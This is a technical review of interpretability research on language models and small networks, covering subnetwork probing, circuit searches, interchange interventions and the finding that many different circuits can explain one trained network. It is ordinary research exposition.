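Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, designed a probe that removes parts of a network instead of adding to it. They left BERT's weights unchanged and gave each neuron in each weight matrix a mask that could switch it off, about 55,000 masks in all. During training, a mask takes random values between 0 and 1, often exactly 0 or exactly 1. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities of these values to reduce

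error on the task + λ × average probability that a mask is not zero.

The second term favours smaller subnetworks. A classifier that turns BERT's activations into labels learns at the same time.

They compared this method with an ordinary one-hidden-layer probe and with fine-tuning, which adjusts all of BERT's weights. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, finding which word each word depends on (dependency parsing), and recognising names of people, places and organisations. The table gives scores out of 100.

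| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Ordinary probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Ordinary probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
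| | Ordinary probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

The subnetwork in the trained layers scored only 5.9 points higher than the one in the random layers on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 32.6 points higher on dependency parsing. The tagging difference is probably small because the trained embeddings already determine most tags. Even the random-layer parsing score of 54.3 may not come from those layers, since the parsing classifier compares pairs of words and can learn which words usually depend on which.

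Cao and colleagues conclude that their subnetwork method detects what a trained model has learned and gives no false positives on a random one. The first claim is well supported, because the method beat the ordinary probe on trained BERT in all three tasks. The claim about random models is too strong, because the two methods scored about the same when the layers were random and the embeddings were trained. On the entirely random model, the subnetwork method did much worse than the probe only on the task involving names.

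They also limited how much information the masks could hold. With one mask for each of 72 weight matrices, or 72 bits, the subnetworks still did well on parts of speech and parsing, whereas the ordinary probe's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. Seventy-two bits cannot store many labels, so the trained layers must contribute much of the solution. But this count excludes the classifier, which has thousands of weights.

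In trained BERT, the subnetworks were concentrated in particular layers, which were lowest for parts of speech, higher for parsing and highest for names. In the model with random layers, they were spread evenly across all layers. A subnetwork's position may therefore be better evidence of training than its accuracy, at least for parts of speech.

### Circuit searches on a shuffled model

Conmy and colleagues ran circuit searches on a "reset network". Their main test used a small transformer with two attention layers and 305 edges. The task was induction, or continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should predict "ley".

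To make the reset network, they shuffled the query, key and value matrices in each attention layer. In models with other kinds of layers, they also shuffled the constants those layers add to their units. Shuffling disrupts what the model has learned but preserves properties such as the average size of the activations in each layer. The embeddings and many other weights keep their trained values, so a reset network is still partly trained.

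They then looked for subnetworks of the reset network whose predictions matched those of the intact, trained model. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. They compared three methods:

- ACDC, the edge-by-edge search that found the 68 edges in GPT-2 Small.
- Subnetwork probing, the method of Cao and colleagues without the classifier. This version rewards agreement with the trained model instead of correct labels.
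- Head importance scoring, which uses gradients to estimate how much replacing each component's activation would change the output, and keeps the components with the highest scores.

ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring all came much closer to the target on the trained network than on the reset one, so their results depend on what the model learned. But subnetwork probing and head importance scoring also made progress on the reset network when they replaced activations with zeros. Subnetwork probing made some progress there even when it used activations from other inputs instead. Conmy and colleagues infer that these two methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

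ACDC may produce fewer false alarms partly because it is a weaker search than gradient descent. The same weakness can make it miss real circuits.

This experiment shows whether a search can create an ability the network lacks, but not how easily a search could find a small circuit that is faithful to the reset network's own outputs. The false-alarm rate for faithful circuits is therefore still unknown.

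### Can pruning create the circuit?

A search can also create a circuit in a trained model by making part of the model better at a task than the whole. Conmy and colleagues ran some searches that rewarded a high score on the task instead of agreement with the model. For indirect object identification (IOI), the score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next word before converting it into a probability. The full GPT-2 Small scores about 4.1, but some of the small subnetworks they found scored over 15.

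Such a subnetwork cannot be an accurate account of how the model performs the task. GPT-2 Small contains attention heads that lower the score of the right name, so a search that rewards a high score for that name favors removing them. This is one reason Conmy and colleagues recommend rewarding agreement with the model's predictions instead.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, combined that objective with gradient descent over a mask for every edge. They learned the masks from 200 IOI sentences and tested them on 36,084 others, all built from 30 patterns. The resulting circuits were as faithful as those from the next-best method and had 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, they found circuits that matched the full model's performance on Boolean expressions with about 0.04% of the edges.

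The test sentences rule out memorisation, but the search could still have created the ability, as with masks on random image networks. Rewarding agreement with the model reduces this risk, because the circuit must also reproduce the model's mistakes and confidence.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the method on two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, and it recovered both circuits perfectly. This shows that the method can find a circuit that exists, but researchers would have to run it on networks without the relevant mechanism to learn how often it finds a circuit that doesn't exist. The results on the reset network are a particular reason to run this test on masks learned by gradient descent.

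### Swapping activations

Researchers who propose a circuit claim that certain parts of a model produce a behaviour. Causal abstraction involves a stronger claim, that the model follows a particular algorithm and represents each of the algorithm's variables in a separate place. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which copy a variable's supposed value from one run of the model into another.

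When we add 27 + 64 by hand, the last digits add up to 11, so we carry 1 and get 91. When we add 18 + 11, we carry nothing. If we add 27 + 64 but use the carry from 18 + 11, we get 81. To test whether a language model stores the carry in a certain group of activations, we run it on both sums, copy those activations from the second run into the first, and check whether its answer changes from 91 to 81.

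Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. An accuracy of 100% means the model and the algorithm give the same answer after every swap tested.

A variable may correspond to a direction in activation space rather than to particular units. To swap along a direction v of length 1, researchers change the activation h of the first run to

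h + (v · h′ − v · h) v,

where h′ is the activation from the second run. This replaces the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. A method called distributed alignment search finds the direction by gradient descent, rewarding directions for which the swaps produce the predicted answers. A high accuracy is therefore again the result of a search.

### A pathway the model does not normally use

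Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway. Their toy network takes a number x and has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it always equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

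| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, first two units from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, swap along the diagonal of the first two units | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along this direction only because the first unit differs, but the swap splits that difference equally between the first two units. The second unit becomes 2 and raises the output by 4. The output is exactly what the network would give for input 5, although the third unit, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. Copying both of the first two units in full has no effect.

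The same thing can happen in a transformer's MLP layers, which sit between its attention layers. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so the hidden units can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that an MLP layer between two components that exchange information is likely to contain such a misleading direction.

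*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a direction found for indirect object identification (IOI) in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task. Swapping the activation along that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%.

Makelov and colleagues also connect the problem to fact editing, in which researchers change a weight matrix to make a model give a different answer, for example about where a landmark is. They show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple weight edit of this kind. Such an edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, which may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts even in layers that did not seem to store them.

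### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but object to calling them illusions. They point out that the toy network can also be understood as computing x − x + x, where two copies of the input normally cancel. A swap along the diagonal changes only one of these copies. On this view, the swap reveals a real but hidden part of the network's structure.

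Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that Makelov and colleagues used to identify illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether a swap along the remainder still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to the third unit, which both sides regard as the correct location. The remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, when it should reach 5, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit.

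This result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in practice, would make the apparent illusion larger. The opposite happens in the toy network, where a swap along (0, 2, 1)/√5 changes the hidden units to 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is exactly 5. But the misleading diagonal has the same remainder, so it passes too. Neither version of the test can therefore tell the two directions apart when there is a single output. Real MLP layers have hundreds of outputs, so the test may work better there.

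Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The swaps in MLP layers had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 0.0 to 4.2%, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, and note that their own work on another model reached about 85%. The low accuracy is compatible with the 46.7% reduction in the logit difference, because roughly halving the model's preference for the right name seldom makes it choose the wrong one. The example is still weaker than one where the swaps consistently changed the answer.

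The two sides mostly agree on what the swaps do but disagree on what to conclude from them. A successful swap along a direction shows that the direction can control the output. Showing that the model normally uses that direction requires further evidence, such as the effect of swapping the whole component. That comparison is not decisive either, because according to *Whose Effect Is It?*, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at the same place.

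### Any algorithm in any network?

Distributed alignment search usually looks for directions, which assumes that the model represents variables linearly. Causal abstraction allows any alignment map, linear or not. An alignment map is a reversible way to rewrite an activation as an equally long list of new numbers. Researchers swap some of these numbers, then reverse the map to get an activation that the network can process.

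Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
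- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable a separate place in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under the first two conditions, each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variables from it and store them in separate places. After a swap, the inverse map only has to output an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third condition ensures that one exists. Because the map itself can calculate the variables, the match is no evidence of how the network solves the task, a problem that powerful probes share.

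The theorem does not prove that researchers can learn such a map from limited data. It also does not apply to random networks, because they cannot solve the task and so fail the last condition. Sutter and colleagues investigated both questions experimentally.

Sutter and colleagues studied a task in which a network receives four short vectors and must decide whether the first two are equal to each other exactly when the last two are. They compared linear maps with small reversible neural networks as ways to locate an algorithm's variables inside the network. On a trained network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which could suggest that the third layer no longer contains the variables. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. On an untrained network, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.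 The 80% figure is the best of five runs, so a typical run may do worse.

In practice, the maps could not match every algorithm. When the variable was the first vector itself, accuracy stayed near 50% for all the maps, although the activations seemed to contain the necessary information. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. The maps researchers train may therefore fail to match an algorithm that a map could match in principle.

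They also used Pythia language models on IOI, with an algorithm that has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the answer is the first name, Juana. If Juana is the giver, the answer is the second name, Kristi. Only the two largest of the four models learned this task. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100% or nearly 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

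The largest model began to perform the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map worked almost perfectly throughout training, even before the first step. Linear maps improved roughly in step with the model and came close to perfect accuracy only once it was fully trained. Linear maps are therefore a better guide to what the model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues note that these maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may also learn part of the task.

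### New names

The result for random language models came from training and test sentences that were different but shared the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

A likely reason is that a trained model already has a general way to copy a name from the sentence to the output, and the map can redirect that copying. In a random model, the map has to learn how to produce each name separately, so it cannot produce names that were not in its training data.

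Testing on new names separated the trained model from the random one, which the original test did not do. That random models can reach 100% is a serious problem for studies that test only on new combinations of familiar items, but it does not show that interchange interventions succeed on random models under every reasonable test. The new-name comparison used only the largest model, so other models and tasks might give different results.

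### Are linear maps enough?

One response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this, stating that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers have found nonlinear representations in smaller networks. But if most researchers look only for linear representations, the lack of known exceptions is weak evidence that none exist.

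Linear maps can also produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia-1b, which handles gender and number correctly, for the false rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" goes with "is" and "the woman next to the counter" with "are". They limited the maps to a rotation of the activations followed by a linear change to two of the rotated coordinates. Swaps based on these maps strongly shifted the model's predictions toward the verbs that the false rule requires.

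The map combines a direction that separates men from women with one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A difference along the first direction becomes a change along the second, as in the toy network, but here neither direction has to be dormant or disconnected. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever two such directions exist and the groups of activations are compact and far enough apart. They prove a similar result for rotations alone under stricter conditions. In the experiment, rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

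The false alarm about women and plural verbs is harmless because nobody would believe the rule. The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, and an established benchmark included the carry as a variable the model might use. Rotations failed to find it, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. Without further tests, a researcher would probably conclude that the model stores the carry in the two dimensions the map had found.

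Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed those two dimensions from the activations, and the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. Accuracy therefore hardly depends on the two dimensions, although the drop is somewhat larger than expected from random variation. Language models can sometimes compensate for missing components, so the small drop is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model does not use these dimensions.

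They also found that similar maps could use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10. Ordinary addition has no such step, so the test accepts false algorithms as easily as the plausible one.

A comparison with a random network might not expose these errors. The false rule about gender passes the test because the trained model represents gender and can control the number of a verb. A random network might lack one of these abilities and fail the test, which would make the false rule look like something the trained model had learned. Testing false algorithms on the trained model avoids this problem.

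## How many different explanations fit one trained network?

Pythia-1b passed a test for a grammatical rule that it does not follow, so a false explanation of a trained network can meet the usual criteria. To find out how many explanations pass, it helps to start with a network small enough for a computer to try every candidate.

Méloux and colleagues did this with networks that compute logic gates, which combine inputs of 0 or 1. AND gives 1 when both inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. Their main example computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. XOR takes several steps. For example, a network could work out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combine the results. An explanation has to identify the intermediate steps the network uses and the units that carry them out.

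### Counting every explanation of a logic gate

Circuit research usually finds the important parts first and asks afterwards what they compute. To imitate this, the researchers had a computer run every possible circuit in the network alone and keep those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each perfect circuit, the computer then looked for a logic gate to describe every unit. Units take continuous values, so a gate also needs a threshold above which a value counts as 1. Sometimes several thresholds work, as for this invented unit:

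| Inputs | Activation | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The unit is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one. An interpretation of a circuit assigns a gate to every unit so that each unit's values follow from those of the units before it. The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

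Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for where the network might carry it out. Here the algorithms were formulas for XOR, and a computer search tested ways to match each intermediate value in a formula to a group of units. A mapping was accepted only if every interchange intervention produced the output that the formula predicted. The search found 159 mappings for just two formulas, including some for each.

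Some of these explanations hardly differ from one another. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network. In several of them, one unit is a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, and another is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. The NOR unit is never 1 when the NAND unit is 0, so a later unit that combines the two can be read as an OR gate or as a copy of the NAND unit. Both readings give the same value for every input to the network. Working through the list shows that the 24 interpretations assign only six different sets of values to the units.

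Even these six differ mainly in where they place the threshold between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit in the circuit has three levels of activation, so a single threshold has to group two of them together. If an explanation allowed each unit three values, no levels would need to be grouped. There are so many interpretations partly because each one describes every unit as a logic gate.

Other ambiguities are more substantial. In the same network, four of the 56 formulas for XOR had valid mappings, 12 in all. Two of these formulas differ only in which value they call true. But in all four, either of two units could encode whether at least one input is 1. Both units pass the intervention tests, so those tests cannot establish which one is the right location.

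### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network width. The table gives the median number of explanations per network, excluding networks for which the search found none.

| Search | Two units per hidden layer | Five units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits first, counting interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms first, counting mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

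The circuit counts are too low, because the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

The number of explanations per gate fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, from one to four, and did not change significantly beyond four. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more to do has fewer spare units. Language models have far more units than these networks, which would suggest more explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which would suggest fewer. These trends therefore do not predict how many explanations a language model has.

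Networks still had several explanations after longer training. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so having several explanations does not show that a network has learned anything.

They then trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and a single output. The computer could search only the last part, from the first three-unit layer to the output, where it found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these, combined with the complete first part, gives a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. The result shows that a more complicated task does not remove the ambiguity. But the part they searched was about as small as the logic networks, so the result does not show what happens when that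 part is large.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Researchers can look for different circuits that do the same job in a language model, even though nobody can list all of its circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for standalone circuits, which must work when every removed edge contributes zero. Its method builds on DiscoGP, a search that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* because earlier circuits often dropped to near-random performance under this test. They argue that if removed edges carry activations from other inputs instead, those activations still contain information about the original input, so only zeros show what a circuit can do alone.

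DiscoGP learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent. The newer method adds a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit, so it reduces

error on the task + λ₁ × size of the circuit + λ₂ × remaining ability of the rest of the model + λ₃ × overlap with earlier circuits.

For indirect object identification (IOI), it found these two circuits in GPT-2 Small:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
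| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

An answer counts as correct if the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. The researchers found similar pairs for eight other tasks, such as choosing "herself" or "himself" and completing the documentation of a computer program. Those circuits were 91 to 100% accurate, and the two in each pair overlapped by 5 to 11%.

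The last row of the table is evidence that GPT-2 Small does not contain two nearly separate mechanisms for IOI, each sufficient on its own. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls below 50%. Either circuit B needs the 96 edges it shares with circuit A, or the rest of the model interferes with circuit B once circuit A is gone. Either way, circuit B cannot take over from circuit A inside the model. The search also makes this result more likely, because it favours circuits whose removal destroys the ability.

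The two circuits also differ less in their components than in their edges. Circuit A uses 68% of the model's components and circuit B uses 73%, although each uses less than 4% of the model's edges. Of the components used by at least one circuit, 64% are used by both, compared with about 54% for two random selections of the same sizes.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

The paper describes an overlap of 4.1% as close to what chance would produce. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges. If every edge were equally likely to enter a circuit, two circuits of these sizes would share about

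1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46 edges,

an overlap of 1.9%. Random variation would rarely change the number by more than 15. The actual number, 96, is about twice as large, even though the search penalised shared edges.

Circuits found without the penalty differ much more from chance. The researchers ran 20 such searches for IOI with different random starts, and the circuits averaged 987 edges and almost 100% accuracy. The table compares them with circuits of the same sizes drawn uniformly at random.

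| | Actual circuits | Even draws |
|---|---|---|
| Edges shared by the first two circuits | 292 | about 27 |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 0 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | about 15,000 |

The circuits are not unique, but they are far from random selections. On average, an edge that appears in any of the 20 circuits appears in three of them. The searches must strongly favour some edges and choose many others only occasionally, because a smaller pool of usable edges cannot explain this overlap by itself. If every search drew evenly from the same 3,000 edges, the first two circuits would share about as many edges as they do, but all 20 together could never include 6,560 different edges. Pythia-160M shows the same pattern, with 50 edges in all 20 circuits and 11,112 in at least one, whereas even draws would put about 25,000 in at least one.

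The run-by-run figures in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggest that repeated searches converge on a common core, although the paper concludes that they do not. In the 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit. The number common to all circuits fell to 11 by the sixteenth search and stayed there. When run alone, those 11 edges still got over 90% of the IOI sentences right.

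Even draws are a crude null model, so the excess over them does not prove a core mechanism either. They ignore that a working circuit needs active paths to the output. Only 157 edges lead into the output of GPT-2 Small, one each from the 144 attention heads, the 12 MLP layers and the input. Two circuits that each used a random half of these edges would share about 39 of them, while two circuits drawn evenly from the whole model would share less than one on average. Any two working circuits will therefore tend to overlap more than even draws, whether or not they use the same mechanism.

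The search method could also produce some of the overlap, because gradient descent may tend to select edges that carry large activations, even in a randomised network. A fairer null model would use connected circuits with a similar number of edges in each part of the network, or circuits that the same search finds after the weights have been randomised. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much of the overlap comes from what GPT-2 Small has learned.

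The paper also offers a theorem, based on subset sums like those behind the results on random networks. It guarantees that two different circuits have nearly the same effect if there are more circuits of a given size than distinguishable sets of outputs on the test sentences. That condition is hard to meet. The proof counts one edge for each attention head and MLP layer. GPT-2 Small has 156 such edges, which allow at most about 2^152 circuits of any one size. But 200 test sentences with only two distinguishable outputs each allow 2^200 sets of outputs. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the pairs that the experiments found.

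### A circuit with three edges

The researchers tried every smaller combination of the 11 shared edges and found a three-edge circuit that gets 86.7% of IOI sentences right. The circuit runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to an attention head in the eleventh layer, then to the output.

The circuit's wiring suggests how it works. Besides queries and keys, an attention head has values, which are the content it passes on. The circuit supplies only the values, so the head has no queries and keys to compare and should weight all the words equally. Every IOI sentence mentions the wrong name twice and the right name once. If the head lowers the score of the words it passes on, as some heads in GPT-2 Small do, it will lower the wrong name's score more, and the right name will score higher. The circuit would then be choosing the name that occurs less often. That rule works on every IOI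 sentence, but it poorly explains how a model might keep track of who gave something to whom.

In the full model, removing any one of the three edges leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, and removing any two lowers it to about 31%. The three edges form a single chain, so removing any one breaks it. The model therefore does not depend on the complete chain, and the drop in accuracy after a second removal must involve the edges' connections with the rest of the model.

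When the researchers prohibited all three edges during the search, DiscoGP no longer found a circuit that scored above 80%. It succeeded again when they split the task by the order of the names. The right answer is always the first name mentioned in one half, as in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", and always the second in the other. The researchers infer that no edge is essential. But splitting the task makes it easier, because a circuit can now succeed by always outputting the name in the same position. The circuits that avoid the three edges may be doing only this, so they are weak evidence that the whole task can be done without those edges.

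*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence that IOI can involve more than one mechanism. It compares circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences with three people instead of two. Across 136 pairs of variants from four tasks and three models, the circuit for one variant often failed on the other. In all three models, there were pairs of IOI variants where each variant's circuit failed on the other. Several circuits may therefore fit "one task" because researchers have grouped together sentences that the model handles differently. If so, the circuits explain different behaviour and don't conflict.

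### Stricter targets leave fewer circuits

The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much of the network's behavior a circuit has to reproduce. The standalone circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, which is one binary choice per sentence. The researchers had removed the sentences that GPT-2 Small gets wrong, so the circuits did not have to reproduce any of its mistakes.

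They tested a stricter target with the edge-pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues, which normally matches the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Removed edges carry activations from a similar sentence to keep each layer's totals within their usual range. The next table compares the stricter target with one that rewards only the right name. It also includes ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, which also uses the full set of probabilities. For ACDC, they varied only the order in which it tested the heads within a layer.

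| Method | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge pruning, right name only | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| Edge pruning, all probabilities | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| ACDC, all probabilities | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |

The two least similar circuits from edge pruning overlapped by 6% with the looser target and 34% with the stricter one. With the stricter target, nearly half of an average circuit's edges appeared in every circuit. The same was true of ACDC, although the other half still varied with arbitrary differences in ordering.

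*All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats the higher overlap as only apparent stability, arguing that the stricter target keeps edges that serve the model's output in general rather than the task. Yu and colleagues similarly object that the target penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. This objection is fair if the goal is to isolate an ability. But if the goal is to explain what the model does with these sentences, its confidence and its other likely words are part of the behaviour, and a target that ignores them will accept circuits that behave differently from the model. Some of the non-uniqueness in the standalone circuits therefore comes from using a target that covers very little of the model's behaviour.

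### Different edges, same computation

Circuits with different edges need not represent different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, a version of induction that uses sequences of random words. They prepared some sequences of rare words and others of common words, and used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models.

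On average, circuits for the same kind of words overlapped by 79% in the smallest model and by 38% in the largest. Circuits drawn uniformly at random in the largest model would overlap by about 1.4%. Circuits for different kinds of words overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same kind, and those for rare words were larger in four of the five models. Someone comparing only edges could easily infer that the models have a separate mechanism for rare words.

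To check whether edges found in the circuits for only one kind of words were specialised for it, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all kinds. The added edges improved performance on other kinds of words 81 to 97% as much as on their own kind. Only 1 to 2% of them appeared in every repeated search. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most kinds of words were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between runs with rare and common words also gave no sign of separate mechanisms.

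To check their method, they trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule. The same analysis detected the difference in all six, so its failure to find one in the Pythia models is informative. However, the analysis tested whether rare and common words need different mechanisms. It did not search for circuits with as little overlap as possible, and it could not detect small differences or differences within a component.

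The copying circuits and the standalone IOI circuits support different conclusions partly because researchers found them in different ways. ACDC matched the full set of output probabilities and did not penalize overlap between circuits. A study could search for copying circuits with little overlap, then test whether their internal activations are interchangeable. This would show whether low overlap ever means a different computation.

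Some variation between circuits is also sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited set of sentences. In GPT-2 Small, they calculated each edge's exact effect on IOI sentences and found that it varied greatly between sentences. When they repeated circuit searches on resampled data, or with slightly different settings, they got very different circuits. More data should reduce the variation that comes from sampling, but it cannot help researchers choose between circuits that are equally faithful on every sentence.

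### Separate groups of neurons that change an answer

Exhaustive counting is possible in language models if researchers first limit the candidates to a few neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* does this with two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. The experiment tried 20 such questions on three small models and kept those for which a model answered the full question and both steps correctly by a sufficient margin.

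For each question, the experimenter chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activations in each subset with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer flips when the model gives a higher logit to Simba than to Scar.

| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by two disjoint subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
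| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The smallest subset that flipped one had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. For 17 of the 28 questions where the full group flipped the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it alone.

Disjoint subsets seem to be more common when the model is less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the margin, the logit difference between the right answer and the intermediate one, was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 questions with a larger margin. The paper presents this as exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the results for Qwen.

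Much of this pattern arises because the neurons' effects were close to additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. With purely additive effects, two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer only if the whole group lowers the margin by more than twice the original margin. The median reduction was 1.5 times the margin for Qwen, 1.9 for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma. Disjoint subsets can still exist slightly below the factor of two because the neurons' combined effects were somewhat smaller than the sum of their individual effects.

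Two disjoint subsets may therefore be two parts of one large push rather than two mechanisms. Part of the push was not specific to the intermediate answer, since activations from unrelated two-step questions also lowered the margin considerably. The disjoint subsets passed the comparison of logits, but nobody checked what the models would write. The experimenter did check this for four subsets of four neurons in Qwen, using the Lion King question. All four made Qwen answer "Simba", but they contained the same two neurons, so they were not disjoint.

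## Does having many explanations make each one worthless?

A circuit can describe something that training produced even if many other circuits are equally faithful. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, a model had to copy the symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, removing the attention heads from three of the four layers impaired copying but not recall from the table, and removing the MLPs from the same layers did the reverse. These models contain two real mechanisms that a network with random weights would lack.

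Guided backpropagation has the opposite problem. Its map of a bone X-ray has no rivals, but it hardly changes when the weights are random.

How much competing explanations weaken each other depends on what a researcher claims. Several circuits can each be enough to produce a behaviour, so finding a second one does not refute the claim that the first is enough. But if the researcher claims that the network produces the behaviour using one circuit's parts and no others, at most one such claim can be true.

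### Two pathways to one output

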